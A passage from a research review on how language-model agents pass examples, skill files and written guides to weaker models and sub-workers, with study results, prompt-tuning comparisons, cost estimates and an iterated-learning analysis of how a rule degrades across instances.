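Failed runs were useful in this experiment, unlike in Jiang and colleagues'. For the larger model, revising the experts' file using only failed runs raised the score from 48.3% to 65.8%. But besides reading the record of a failure, the instances that studied it could open the spreadsheets, compare the output with the correct answer and test a possible fix. They left out failures they couldn't explain. The merged guide could also draw on many tasks, whereas Jiang and colleagues used five runs of a single task.

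Ni and colleagues also compared the revised experts' file with ReasoningBank, which stores a written lesson from each run and retrieves the most relevant one for a new task. The file scored 69.8% with the larger model and 29.7% with the smaller one, while ReasoningBank scored 56.0% and 20.5%. Both methods use written advice, so the comparison doesn't show how well the original traces would have worked as examples.

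### An agent's own successes as examples

Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025), in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, used the traces themselves as examples. Their agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and started with 4 to 18 human-written examples. It then worked through hundreds or thousands of practice tasks and saved the trace whenever it succeeded.

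For a new task, a search program found saved traces with similar goals and plans. At each step, it compared the agent's current reasoning with the reasoning in those traces and gave the agent a few steps around the closest match. The agent therefore saw parts of several traces, and those parts could change as it worked.

Sarukkai and colleagues left out failed runs because it is hard to tell which steps in them were good and which were bad. Successful runs can mislead as well, since an agent may make a poor decision and still finish the task. To find the useful ones, the team gave each trace a score:

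Q = (o₁f₁ + … + oₙfₙ) ÷ (f₁ + … + fₙ)

Here fᵢ is the number of times the agent retrieved the trace during task i, and oᵢ is 1 if it completed that task and 0 if not. If the agent retrieved a trace five times in one successful task, three times in another, and twice in a failed one, the score is 8 ÷ 10, or 0.8. A trace could score well just because the agent used it on easy tasks. The team reduced this problem by comparing only traces of successful attempts at the same practice task, and kept the highest-scoring one for each task.

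The table gives the percentage of new tasks that the agent completed.

| Test | People's examples | With all its own successes | With the best trace for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household tasks in a text game | 73 | 89 | 90 |
| InterCode-SQL, questions about databases | 75 | 79 | 81 |
| Wordcraft, combining elements to make new ones | 55 | 64 | 72 |

On ALFWorld, the result rose to 93% when the team also built up several collections of traces in parallel and replaced the weaker ones with copies of the stronger ones. The larger GPT-4o scored 88% with only people's examples, so a good collection of traces helped at least as much as a better model.

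Most of the gain came early. After 100 practice tasks, the agent scored 84% on ALFWorld, compared with 89% after 3,500. An earlier system called AutoManual, in which agents write a manual from experience, scored 72% on ALFWorld with GPT-4o-mini alone and 91% with the stronger GPT-4 Turbo added. But AutoManual learned from only 36 tasks and used specially designed tools, so the difference doesn't show that traces are better than manuals.

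### Why the results differ

The most successful methods all used evidence from real attempts or from people who knew the work. Without either, a model can only write down what it already expects. That may explain why Qwen3.5's first draft hardly helped. It also resembles the earlier finding that models can write plausible rules without using their examples.

They also had a reliable way to tell good work from bad. Sarukkai and colleagues' test environments showed whether each task had succeeded, and Ni and colleagues' model could check spreadsheets against correct answers. Many jobs have no such check. An agent that writes to an angry customer may not find out whether its reply was good, and could save a bad one as an example.

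The new task also has to be similar enough to the old ones. Jiang and colleagues tested their agents on the same tasks that the earlier runs had attempted, which should have favoured both records and skill files. Sarukkai and colleagues used new tasks of the same kinds as before and retrieved the closest traces. Retrieval is less useful when nothing similar is available. Ni and colleagues did not test ReasoningBank on questions about tables because its stored lessons were about tasks too different from these.

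A guide can be useful for a wider range of tasks if it contains general habits. The smaller Qwen3.5 model wrote a skill file from its failures on spreadsheet tasks. When the larger model used this file to answer questions about tables, it scored 57.7 points higher than with a guide written from general knowledge. But the same file lowered the larger model's score on one of the spreadsheet measures by 7.7 points, so a guide that transfers well to one kind of task may still hurt performance on another.

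Guides may also depend on the program that runs the agent. Jiang and colleagues gave the records and skill files from Codex to Gemini CLI, which has different prompts and tools, but they present the results only in a chart. Belikova and colleagues give clearer evidence about switching models. Guides based on traces from several models scored 73.1% when other models used them, while those based on a single model's traces scored between 36.0% and 59.4%. A procedure that appears in several models' work is less likely to be peculiar to one model.

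Even a guide to a single skill can become too specialised. Belikova and colleagues had a model revise a guide to working with PDF files for either project managers or data scientists. The revised guides improved results by 11.7 and 6.2 points in the jobs they were for, but lowered them by 4.8 to 7.5 points when swapped. Project managers mostly needed summaries, while data scientists needed to extract data. The appliance firm could have the same problem if it gave a guide to reading invoices to an agent that reads repair manuals.

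## What helps a weaker model learn from a stronger one?

A stronger model can use solved examples or written guidance to pass on some of the knowledge a weaker model lacks, but a guide that suits the stronger model may make the weaker one do worse. In the most direct comparison, written guidance worked better than examples after its writer had revised it in response to the weaker model's mistakes, but a summary written in one go was unreliable.

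### Good guides that hurt weaker agents

In *Skill Transfer*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the same skill files on stronger and weaker agents. The files, which covered spreadsheets, financial documents and data analysis, helped the stronger agents on every test, but the weaker agents did worse with a file than without one in six of eight tests. On spreadsheet tasks, Anthropic's skill file raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 59.0% to 67.5% but lowered GPT-5.4-mini's from 48.0% to 39.5%.

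The researchers' explanation is that the files leave out steps that a strong agent takes anyway. In one spreadsheet task, a weaker agent recalculated the workbook, saw no errors and stopped without reopening the file to check the cells it had changed.

To fix this, the team had a model compare the two agents' runs on the same tasks and add the missing steps to the skill file. The weaker agent then tried again, for up to six rounds, and the team kept the version of the file that did best on separate tasks. The revised files gave the best or joint-best result in all eight tests. GPT-4.1-mini went from 25.5% to 48.5% on the spreadsheet tasks. GPT-5.4 also did better with that file, reaching 76.5%, so it had probably been skipping some of the same steps.

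But explicit steps can't make up for an ability the model lacks. On questions about old US Treasury documents, GPT-4.1-mini scored only 18.6% with its revised files, while GPT-5.4 scored 57.1% with the original ones.

How much a skill file helps depends on its source as well as its reader. In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026), a skill file based on GPT-5.4's runs raised the scores of all six models tested by 1.8 to 9.5 points, while one based on a much weaker model's runs lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2.0 points. But *WikiSkill* (2026) found that stronger models don't always produce better skill files, because some of the advice works around problems that only one model has.

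*MemCollab* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared several sources of notes for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. The table shows the model's accuracy on competition maths (MATH500) and programming problems (HumanEval).

| Source of the notes | MATH500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 52.2% | 42.7% |
| Its own attempts | 60.0% | 42.7% |
| A 32-billion-weight model's attempts | 50.6% | 34.1% |
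| Comparisons between its own attempts | 58.4% | 73.3% |
| Comparisons between the two models' attempts | 67.0% | 74.4% |

Notes from the stronger model alone made the weaker model perform worse. The best notes came from comparing a better and a worse attempt at the same problem, and recording what to do and what to avoid. The stronger model helped much more in maths than on the programming problems, where comparing the weaker model's own attempts worked almost as well.

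### A guide corrected against the student's mistakes

Lu and Wang (2026), in *Universal Textual Teaching for LLMs*, compared a corrected guide with both solved examples and a plain summary. They call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. Both models first attempt every problem five times. Some of the problems on which the teacher does better then become teaching material, which the models work through in batches of 16:

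1. The student attempts each problem with the current version of the guide.
2. If it fails, the teacher model reads the marking program's feedback and writes a short diagnosis of what the student needs to learn.
3. The teacher model writes a worked solution that concentrates on this point. The program discards the solution if it is wrong.
4. The teacher model merges the lessons from the batch into the guide, which has a target limit of 1,000 words.
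5. The student repeats the batch with the old and new guides. The new one replaces the old one only if the student gets at least as many problems right with it.

The teacher was DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the students were Qwen3.6-27B and the smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash. The models solved olympiad maths problems and wrote code for graphics chips (GPUs). The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

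| Help in the prompt | Qwen, maths | Qwen, GPU code | DeepSeek Flash, maths | DeepSeek Flash, GPU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 9.2 | 27.6 | 9.4 |
| One solved example | 57.7 | 45.8 | 35.0 | 39.2 |
| Three solved examples | 54.8 | 46.6 | 35.4 | 40.6 |
| Teacher's summary | 32.8 | 10.2 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| GEPA | 61.9 | 32.6 | 41.1 | 34.8 |
| Full guide | 62.4 | 50.0 | 51.7 | 48.6 |

The teacher wrote the summary by turning the teaching problems into general advice, without seeing how the student did. The summary helped DeepSeek Flash about as much as three examples did, but it barely helped Qwen. The full guide had the best result in every column.

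GEPA, an automatic method, also rewrites an instruction in response to mistakes, but without the teacher's worked solutions. It nearly matched the guide on maths problems with Qwen, but did worse than a single example on GPU code. So correcting an instruction helps, but may not be enough by itself.

Removing parts of the procedure gives some idea of which ones mattered. Lu and Wang had DeepSeek Flash answer 42 maths problems twice each, using problems they had kept out of the teaching material. It got 28 of the 84 answers right with no guide and 47 with the full method. Without the check in step 5, it got 33. Without the diagnosis in step 2, it got 41, which is close enough to the full method's score that the difference could be chance.

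### Did the teacher's knowledge make the difference?

Both students outscored their teacher, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The teacher got 51.4% on maths and 19.6% on GPU code without help, while Qwen with the guide got 62.4% and 50.0%. The guide must therefore have done something besides pass on the teacher's ability.

On GPU code, much of the gain probably came from learning how to present an answer. A single solved example raised Qwen from 9.2% to 45.8%. The guide for DeepSeek Flash likewise includes advice to write the code immediately, because a model that reasons too long may reach its length limit before answering. The guide also contains a code template, so it isn't purely a description.

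The comparison also gives the guide an advantage over the examples, because the scores include the problems used to write the guide, whereas the maths examples came from outside this set. Some of the guide's maths advice is very specific, such as how to construct the height of a tetrahedron from its six edges. On problems left out of the teaching material, Qwen's maths accuracy rose from 9.7% to 64.8%, so the guide was useful for new problems too. But Lu and Wang selected those problems because Qwen did worse on them than the teacher, and it might have done somewhat better on a second try anyway. They don't report how well the examples worked on these problems alone.

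A student model can also learn from another model's mistakes. A guide based on DeepSeek Flash's mistakes raised Qwen to 60.1% on maths, close to the 62.4% it scored with a guide based on its own. The guide was less useful for GPU code, where Qwen scored 41.2%, below its score with one example. When the much stronger Claude Opus 5 wrote the guide, again using DeepSeek Flash's mistakes, Qwen scored 65.8% on maths and 51.0% on GPU code. A better teacher may therefore matter more than basing the guide on the student's own mistakes.

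### Which notes does a weaker model need?

In *Artifact Distillation*, Ozdayi and Wadhwa (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 write short notes for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus tried about 20 problems of each kind and wrote general advice after each one. If its answer was wrong, it saw the correct one and wrote new notes. Each note began with a line describing when to use it. Haiku read only these lines to choose notes, then tried a new problem with the full text of the notes it chose. The table gives average scores out of 100 on about 30 new problems per task.

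| Task | Haiku | Haiku with notes | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words into hidden groups | 67.6 | 66.6 | 91.6 |
| Competition maths | 55.9 | 55.2 | 94.5 |
| Counting the pieces of cut shapes | 58.7 | 70.7 | 82.0 |
| Matching columns between tables | 49.8 | 67.5 | 79.7 |

The notes helped on only two of the four tasks, and not on maths, where Opus had its largest lead. Ozdayi and Wadhwa conclude that a note helps only if it applies to many problems and supplies a step the student is missing.

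The popular notes for cut shapes did both. One was to trace the whole boundary of each piece and count its corners. Haiku did this in 23% of its answers without the notes and 46% with them. In the table task, Haiku had been matching too few columns, and the notes corrected this.

The most popular note for the word groups was to look for a hidden word that combines with all the others, as "room" does with "bath" and "rest". Haiku already tried this in 87% of its answers. The maths notes did contain new techniques, but few of the new problems needed them, and Haiku chose no notes in 75% of runs.

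This explanation fits all four tasks, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results. It would be more convincing if it predicted which notes would help on other tasks. For the appliance firm, it suggests that a note about customers who write twice would help a smaller model. A note that thawing food is urgent would apply often but probably add nothing.

### Notes with examples in them

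Ozdayi and Wadhwa also had Opus clean up the notes. It removed 74 of the 243, mostly because they repeated others. Haiku's score then fell from 70.7 to 64.0 on cut shapes and from 67.5 to 61.5 on tables.

For the cut shapes, Opus usually kept the shorter of two similar notes. Of the duplicates it removed, 38% contained a concrete example, compared with 16% of the notes it kept. A weaker model may need the example to carry out the advice, even if a stronger model removes it as redundant.

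This is only a hint, because the drop on cut shapes was not statistically significant and the percentages seem to represent about six notes in each group. The cleaning also removed whole notes, so the loss could come from having less advice or less repetition. Repetition seems to have mattered in the table task, where Opus removed as duplicates three of the four notes Haiku had chosen most often. Haiku then chose contradictory notes more often. Qwen3.5-27B, however, did slightly better overall with the cleaned notes. A direct test would keep every note and delete only the examples.

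### Solved examples from a stronger model

In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) gave LLaMA-7B solved questions with explanations by the much larger LLaMA-65B. The small model's accuracy on new questions rose from 55% to 61.6%, compared with 59% when the examples had no explanations. When the examples used the small model's own explanations, its accuracy fell as the number of examples grew, perhaps because the explanations included its mistakes. In the studies where models learned well from their own solutions, the researchers had kept only the correct ones.

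Examples can help agents much more. In *Inference-Time Distillation*, Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1-mini retrieved excerpts of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traces. GPT-4.1-mini's success rate rose from 18% to 87% on ALFWorld, close to Claude's 89%. On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate apps such as email and calendars, it rose from 28% to 55%.

The team didn't compare the traces with a written guide. It is also unclear how much the stronger teacher helped on ALFWorld, since GPT-4o-mini had done about as well there with traces of its own successes. A weaker agent may only need a successful run of a similar task, whoever produced it. The advantage of a stronger teacher is that it can supply such runs for tasks the weaker agent can't yet do.

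### How specific should an answer be?

A worked solution may fit one case so closely that it is hard to use for the next. *How²* (Dagan, Keller and Lascarides, 2025) tested this in a game based on Minecraft, in which an agent using Llama 3.3 70B has to make an object from the items in its inventory. The agent could ask a teacher how to make something. In one version it received a new answer every time it asked, and in another it stored the answers and reused them when it needed the same information again.

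The teacher gave four kinds of answer. The table shows the agent's success rate on a set of tasks in which the same objects came up often. Without a teacher, the agent succeeded 21% of the time.

| Kind of answer | Example | New answer each time | Stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact moves | Move one item from slot I16 to A1 | 58% | 32% |
| Moves without inventory slots | Move the glass to A1 | 53% | 41% |
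| The same moves, grouped by subgoal | To craft the bottle, move the glass to A1 … | 56% | 46% |
| General description | Arrange the glass in a small V | 51% | 41% |

Answers that gave exact moves worked best for the task at hand but worst when the agent reused them, because the glass might be in a different slot next time. Answers that grouped the moves by subgoal scored two points lower on the first task, a difference that could be chance, and were the most useful later.

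Dagan and colleagues then had the agent rewrite each answer in more general terms before storing it, and check whether a stored answer suited the current task. The agent now succeeded in 49% to 53% of tasks with all four kinds of answer. It needed the teacher in about half the tasks, compared with more than 90% when it stored nothing. A specific answer can therefore be useful later if the model receiving it can separate the method from the details.

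Three of the four teachers filled in templates using a planning program that could solve the game, and the fourth used Llama to put the program's plan into general terms. None of them was a stronger language model, so the experiment shows which answers a model can use, but not whether a stronger model would choose to write them.

### Do models consider what the learner knows?

A teacher has to work out what the learner is missing to choose the right advice. Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on this with a game in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*. A learner moves down a network of circles worth different numbers of points, but knows only some of the connections. The model, as teacher, sees the whole network and the learner's route, and may reveal one connection.

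Suppose the learner moves to a circle worth one point when it could have moved to one worth three. It presumably didn't know about the connection to the three-point circle, so the teacher should reveal it. A teacher that ignored the learner's moves might reveal whichever connection joins the most valuable circles, even if the learner already knew it.

Most models chose well, and their choices best fitted a calculation that infers what the learner doesn't know and then picks the most helpful connection. But Harootonian and colleagues point out that a model could make the same choices with a learned shortcut. The models were also told that the learner always takes the best route it knows. A model writing a guide for another model has no such simple rule for working out what its reader lacks.

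The researchers also had the models first mark three connections that the learner probably didn't know. This exercise had improved people's teaching in an earlier study. The models marked sensible connections, but their later teaching didn't reliably improve and sometimes got worse. So adding "think about what the reader doesn't know" to a prompt may not produce a better guide.

Saha and colleagues found that predicting which questions a student model needed help with improved its accuracy more than tailoring the explanations did. Choosing questions this way raised accuracy by up to 7 points when the teacher could explain only a fifth of them. Tailored explanations added 2.4 points with the larger pair of models, which was not statistically significant.

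Feedback from the student was a better guide to which questions to explain than the teacher's predictions. When the choice was based on how much each explanation actually changed the student's confidence in the right answer, the student's accuracy reached 76% with a fifth of the questions explained. With predictions alone, accuracy never rose above 71%, however many questions the teacher explained. But getting that feedback requires testing every explanation on the student first, using questions with known answers.

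## How would examples be passed inside a scheme that splits up a task?

Each sub-worker can have its own examples, chosen for its part of the task. Researchers built a scheme like this in 2022, but in current products the instance that divides up the work mostly briefs the others with written instructions. If the sub-workers run on the same model as the instance sending the examples, the examples can pass on what the sender has read or worked out, and can get a sub-worker to use an ability it already has. They can't give it a new ability from the sender's weights, because it has the same weights.

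### A few examples for every step

Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposed Prompting*, gave each step of a task its own few-shot prompt. One of their tasks was to take the letter at a given position in each word of a name and join the letters with spaces. For the fourth letters of "Herbert Alexander Simon", the answer is "b x o".

One instance, the decomposer, sees three solved cases that show which questions to ask and in what order. A program sends each question to a sub-worker, whose prompt contains examples of that step only:

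| Job of the sub-worker | Number of examples | One of the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Split a name into words, or a word into letters | 4 | "Alan" → A, l, a, n |
| Find a letter in a word | 3 | position 1 in "Augusta" → A |
| Find an item in a numbered list | 6 | position 4 in the numbered letters of "Alexander" → x |
| Join a list | 5 | b, x, o → "b x o" |

The sub-worker that finds letters splits the job between two others, one that numbers the letters and one that picks the right one. The researchers added this split because their GPT-3 model had trouble finding a letter directly, and they note that examples alone can't solve some steps.

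They tested the scheme on the third letter, which none of the examples had covered, and on names of up to five words. Accuracy stayed close to 100% as the names got longer. It dropped noticeably when a single prompt was used to teach the whole task, even if its examples went through the same small steps. The model made the same kinds of mistake with both versions, such as picking "c" as the third letter of "Nancy", but made them more often with the single prompt.

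Khot and colleagues did not test sub-workers given only a written instruction. The experiment therefore shows that separate sets of examples can work better than one long prompt, but not that examples work better than instructions.

### A developer who repairs the steps

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a method from Ought, the group that developed factored cognition, in which a developer improves the steps. The developer splits a task into a few steps, runs them on cases with known answers, and reads the records of failed runs to find the step that went wrong. They then change that step and try again.

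One task was to report how well patients in a medical trial had kept to their treatment. The program selected relevant paragraphs from the paper and then wrote an answer. The original version was right 53% of the time, and a better way of selecting paragraphs raised accuracy to 61%. Adding experts' answers as examples to the writing step raised it to 70%. The same addition raised accuracy on questions about language research from 55% to 69%.

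The examples mostly showed how much detail the experts wanted. With them, the model added that patients took in about 400 kcal a day, when it might otherwise have written only that both groups had "good compliance". The experts only had to answer questions as they normally would and didn't need to know how the program worked.

Examples were less reliable in the selection step. There they lowered accuracy on the treatment question from 61% to 55%, although they helped the program list a paper's experiments. A developer therefore has to test examples separately in each step.

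The developers' account of their reasoning was only partly useful. They wrote two procedures for deciding whether a trial had used a placebo, based on how they decided this themselves. One listed the groups of patients and checked each for a placebo, while the other looked for evidence in every paragraph. Together the procedures raised accuracy from 71% to 98%, but the records showed that nearly all of the gain came from checking every paragraph.

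### Written briefs in current products

According to the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the user's request goes to the main instance, which delegates by writing a prompt for a subagent. A subagent that the user has defined runs on the same model as the main instance by default. Only the subagent's final message returns to the main instance, according to Anthropic's guide for developers.

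Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* advises users to define the scope of each task and specify what the subagent should return. Lecture slides from UT Austin, based on Anthropic's account of its research system, list the objective, output, tools and boundaries as the four parts of a good brief. The slides' sample brief, which includes no worked example, asks a subagent to find out why a PDF of a schedule is out of date. The subagent must return the cause, the relevant line of code and one small fix, without editing any files, and stop after 12 minutes.

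Examples can still reach a subagent in other ways. A user can load up to 32 skill files when the subagent starts, and these may contain worked cases. A subagent can also keep a memory folder between conversations, with notes on a user's preferences and corrections. A correction such as "this complaint should have been urgent" is close to a labelled example. A subagent that starts as a copy of the conversation also gets any examples the conversation contains.

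### Tuning the prompts of several steps at once

It is hard to tune the prompts in a program with several steps, because developers often know only whether the final answer was right. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, developed a method for this called MIPRO:

1. It runs the program on training cases. When the final answer scores well, it saves what each step received and produced as a possible example for that step.
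2. A second model writes several instructions for each step, using a summary of the data and the program, and some of the successful runs.
3. It tries combinations of instructions and examples on small batches of cases, and uses the scores to predict which other combinations are worth trying.

The researchers tested MIPRO on seven programs, three with one step and four with several, and compared it with methods that tuned only the instructions or only the examples. Llama 3 8B ran the programs, and GPT-3.5 wrote most of the instructions. The table gives average scores on new cases over five runs. The "instructions" column shows results for MIPRO without examples, and the "examples" column shows results for a random search.

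| Task | Untuned | Instructions | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles with nested negation | 69.1 | 71.5 | 75.4 | 79.4 |
| Questions that need two Wikipedia articles (HotPotQA) | 36.1 | 36.8 | 45.8 | 46.4 |
| The same questions, with rules about the form of the answer | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
| Finding articles to check a claim | 25.3 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 39.0 |
| Classifying irises | 40.9 | 36.4 | 94.1 | 88.6 |
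| Classifying irises, with a spelling mistake in the prompt | 32.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 68.7 |
| Diagnosing heart disease | 26.8 | 25.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |

Examples did better than instructions on six of the seven tasks, and using both gave the highest score on five. Instructions mattered more when the form of the answer depended on whether it was a person, a date, a place or something else, perhaps because a few examples may not cover every such rule. But the starting instruction already stated the rules, and the researchers say their method could not have derived them all from the data.

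On the heart disease task, by contrast, examples raised the score by more than 50 points. The starting instruction gave no criteria for a diagnosis, and the rewritten ones didn't add any that helped. But the untuned program scored only 26.8% on a choice between two answers, far below guessing, so some of the gain may have come from learning how to answer rather than how to diagnose.

A year later, rewritten instructions did better on their own. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) had a model read the records of a few runs, along with written feedback such as error messages, and rewrite the instruction for one step. GEPA keeps the new instruction if it improves the score on those cases. To avoid getting stuck on one approach, it sometimes goes back to an earlier version that was best on some cases, even if its average score was lower.

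The researchers compared GEPA with a newer version of MIPRO on six tasks. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4.1 Mini.

| Task | Untuned | MIPROv2, instructions only | MIPROv2, both | GEPA, instructions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 38.0 | 38.0 | 58.0 | 69.0 |
| Delegating a request without revealing private details | 78.6 | 91.9 | 83.4 | 94.5 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 49.3 | 48.7 | 51.3 | 59.3 |
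| Average of all six tasks | 53.0 | 57.1 | 58.7 | 65.2 |

GEPA also had the higher average with the smaller Qwen3 8B, at 54.9 compared with 47.8 for MIPROv2. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, much of the success of tuned instructions had come from examples copied into them. GEPA's instructions more often explained what to do. One instruction for writing search queries was to look for information missing from the first search instead of rephrasing the question, though it also included a few short examples.

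GEPA's lead doesn't show that examples have become useless, because GEPA had written feedback to learn from, while MIPRO's search relies on scores. Within MIPROv2, adding examples raised the average slightly, with a gain of 20 points on HotPotQA and a loss of more than eight points on the delegation task. The main comparison also has no version that adds examples to GEPA's instructions.

All these programs had fixed steps, which the researchers could run hundreds or thousands of times. A lead instance that divides each new problem differently has no labelled cases for a step it has just invented. It has to write the brief without testing it, or look for similar past work.

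### What can one copy of a model teach another?

An instance's answer to a new case x depends on its weights and on the text it has been given or has produced. For a sender and a sub-worker that run on the same model, the probabilities of an answer y are

sender: p(y | x, W, C)

sub-worker: p(y | x, W, M)

where W is the shared weights, C is everything the sender has read and written so far, and M is the message to the sub-worker. The two instances differ only in C and M. Any advantage that the sender has must therefore come from C, and the message can help by passing on the useful part of it. This may be a fact from a file, a solution that took hours to find or a pattern in the clerks' decisions.

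A message can also help without containing anything new to the sub-worker, if it brings out an ability that the sub-worker would not otherwise have used. This may have happened in the iris task, where using Llama 3 8B's own successful runs as examples raised its score from 40.9% to 94.1%. The evidence isn't clean, because the program used the correct labels to choose which runs to keep, so the examples also contained information about flowers that may not have been in the model's weights.

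The argument doesn't limit what examples from people or stronger models can teach. It also allows for a model learning a new skill from a prompt, as Llama 2 did when it learned to tell two people's private messages apart. An instance that has learned this could pass on the messages it learned from.

As a simple test, suppose the lead instance has read several hundred of the clerks' decisions on sorting complaints, and a new instance has to label three complaints. The table shows what we would expect if the argument is right.

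| What the new instance receives | Thawing freezer | Furious letter about a scratch | Second polite letter about an invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short task description | urgent | perhaps urgent | routine |
| Examples that the lead made up before reading the decisions | urgent | routine | routine |
| The clerks' decisions, including some on repeat customers | urgent | routine | urgent |

The new instance probably knows that anger and urgency are different, but it may need an example to apply this to the scratched door.

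To run the test, the firm could have two instances write 16 examples each, one with the decisions in its prompt and one without. New instances would then use each set to sort complaints from repeat customers. If both sets helped equally, the model must have already learned such a custom, and the examples only prompted it to apply it. If only the first instance's examples helped, they must have passed on something from its prompt. The firm should also try a one-sentence rule written by the first instance. If the rule works as well as the examples, the sub-workers don't need the examples.

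### Where would the examples come from?

A scheme that uses examples has four main places to get them:

| Source | Cost | Reliability | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human designer | People's time for every kind of step | Good for cases the designer thought of | Easy if the designer knows the right answer |
| The lead instance | Text that it has to write or copy | Depends on what the lead has read | Hard for invented cases, easier for copied ones |
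| The sub-worker's own attempts | Extra runs | Good if a test removes wrong answers | Easy for code or sums, hard for matters of judgement |
| Past verified work | Storage and search | Good if the task and rules are still the same | Somebody has already checked the answer |

Even experts' examples need to be chosen carefully. Reppert and colleagues tried using paragraphs as examples of irrelevant text whenever an expert had not marked them. Many of these paragraphs did contain an answer, so the team got better results using only the paragraphs that experts had marked.

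A lead instance can write examples for a step that nobody planned for, but it may make up cases that fit its expectations. The firm's lead instance could describe a furious customer and label the complaint "urgent", although the clerks would disagree. It would be safer to copy real decisions and cite the original records, so that a person or program can check them.

The sub-worker can easily follow the style of its own solutions, and these worked well as examples in several earlier experiments when researchers kept only the correct ones. In a program with several steps, however, a correct final answer doesn't guarantee that each step was good. MIPRO would save a poor search query as an example if the program still reached the right answer.

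The firm's best source of examples is probably its past verified work, because the clerks have already sorted thousands of complaints. The lead could choose the most relevant cases and add a sentence about any rule that has changed. New kinds of step have no such archive, so a person would need to write the first examples or check the sub-worker's first attempts.

### What would 84 calls cost?

Suppose that a lead instance splits a problem into four parts, each sub-worker splits its part into four more, and those workers do the same once more. The number of delegated calls is

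4 + 4² + 4³ = 4 + 16 + 64 = 84

If each call includes a 120-token instruction, the briefs add up to 84 × 120 = 10,080 tokens. If each call includes 16 examples of 150 tokens instead, the briefs add up to 84 × 16 × 150 = 201,600 tokens, or 20 times as much. With one more level of splitting, there would be 340 calls, and the totals would be 40,800 tokens with instructions and 816,000 with examples.

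These figures count only the briefs, and the work itself may use far more tokens. The cost also depends on whether the senders write new examples for every call or a program copies them from a file, since providers usually charge more for text a model writes than for text it reads. Giving three well-chosen examples in each call would take 37,800 tokens in total. If only ten of the 84 workers had to apply the clerks' habit, the scheme could give every worker an instruction and also give those ten all 16 examples, for a total of 34,080 tokens.

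Long briefs can waste tokens. GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, yet they scored higher on average. But leaving the clerks' habit out of an instruction to save tokens is not worthwhile if people then have to correct the labels by hand.

### Do examples bring back what splitting removed?

One reason to split a task is to let each worker concentrate on a small part of it. Garg (2026), in *The Orchestrator's Tax*, argues from experience with one project that subagents are useful mainly because they keep material out of the lead instance's context, where everything competes for the model's attention. The same concern applies to a sub-worker given 2,400 tokens of examples. It may copy an accidental pattern in them, or follow one bad example instead of the rule.

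Examples also make each step harder for people to check. A person can read a 120-token instruction and see what the sub-worker should do. With 16 labelled complaints, the person can check every label and still not know which rule the sub-worker will infer.

A sub-worker needs examples only of its own step. In Khot and colleagues' scheme, the sub-worker that joined letters was not given any information about how the decomposer had split up a name. Splitting a task can also make room for more examples. On one set of questions about long texts, the researchers had to shorten the texts to fit at least four complete solutions into a single GPT-3 prompt. After they split the task, each sub-worker's prompt had room for eight solved questions, and the scheme scored higher than the single prompt.

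Sub-workers with the same job can share one set of examples, so people need to check it only once. The people checking can find out which rule the examples convey by testing a sub-worker on pairs of cases that differ in a single detail. 2,400 tokens of examples is still much less than a full copy of the lead's context. If that context were 50,000 tokens long, copying it to all 84 workers would take 4.2 million tokens.

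This reply works only if the step contains everything the habit depends on. A sub-worker that receives a single complaint, such as "My new hose has not come," may not be able to tell whether the customer has written before. Even perfect examples wouldn't help with that complaint unless the lead instance also sent the customer's earlier letters, or at least a note of how many there were.

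## What is lost or added when examples pass through many instances?

If each instance infers the rule and writes new examples of it for the next, the model's ordinary expectations tend to replace an unusual rule. Forwarding the original examples stops this loss from building up. Examples can also pass on unintended habits, which are hard to notice because they may not show in any single example.

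### Learning from the last learner

In iterated learning, a learner sees some data, infers the rule behind it and writes new data for the next learner, who does the same. Researchers first used this model to study how languages change, since people learn a language from others who learned it the same way.

In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) analyzed chains in which each learner learns from the previous one's examples. They assumed that all the learners use Bayes' rule with the same prior, and that each picks a rule at random, weighted by how probable each rule seems given those examples. As the chain grows, the chance that the latest learner holds a particular rule approaches that rule's prior probability, whatever the first learner believed. This happens because the prior affects every inference in the chain, while the first learner's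 data is only one piece of evidence.

This can happen quickly, as in the example of the appliance firm's complaints. As in the earlier calculation for a single prompt, the prior is 0.05 for the clerks' habit and 0.95 for the usual convention, and a label fits the right rule 90% of the time. Suppose the first instance has learned the habit and writes three new complaints from repeat customers, all of which would be routine under the convention. The next instance reads only these three complaints.

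| Labels that fit the habit | Chance of this | Next instance's probability for the habit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.975 | 0.710 |
| 2 | 0.243 | 0.321 | 0.078 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The products add up to 0.79, which is the chance that the habit survives one passing. An instance that has settled on the convention can also lead its reader to the habit by accident, but the chance of this is only about 1%. Together, these figures give

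chance of the habit after n passings = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.778ⁿ

The next table compares this chain with three others.

| What each instance does | 1 passing | 3 passings | 5 passings | 10 passings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes three new examples | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Writes five new examples | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
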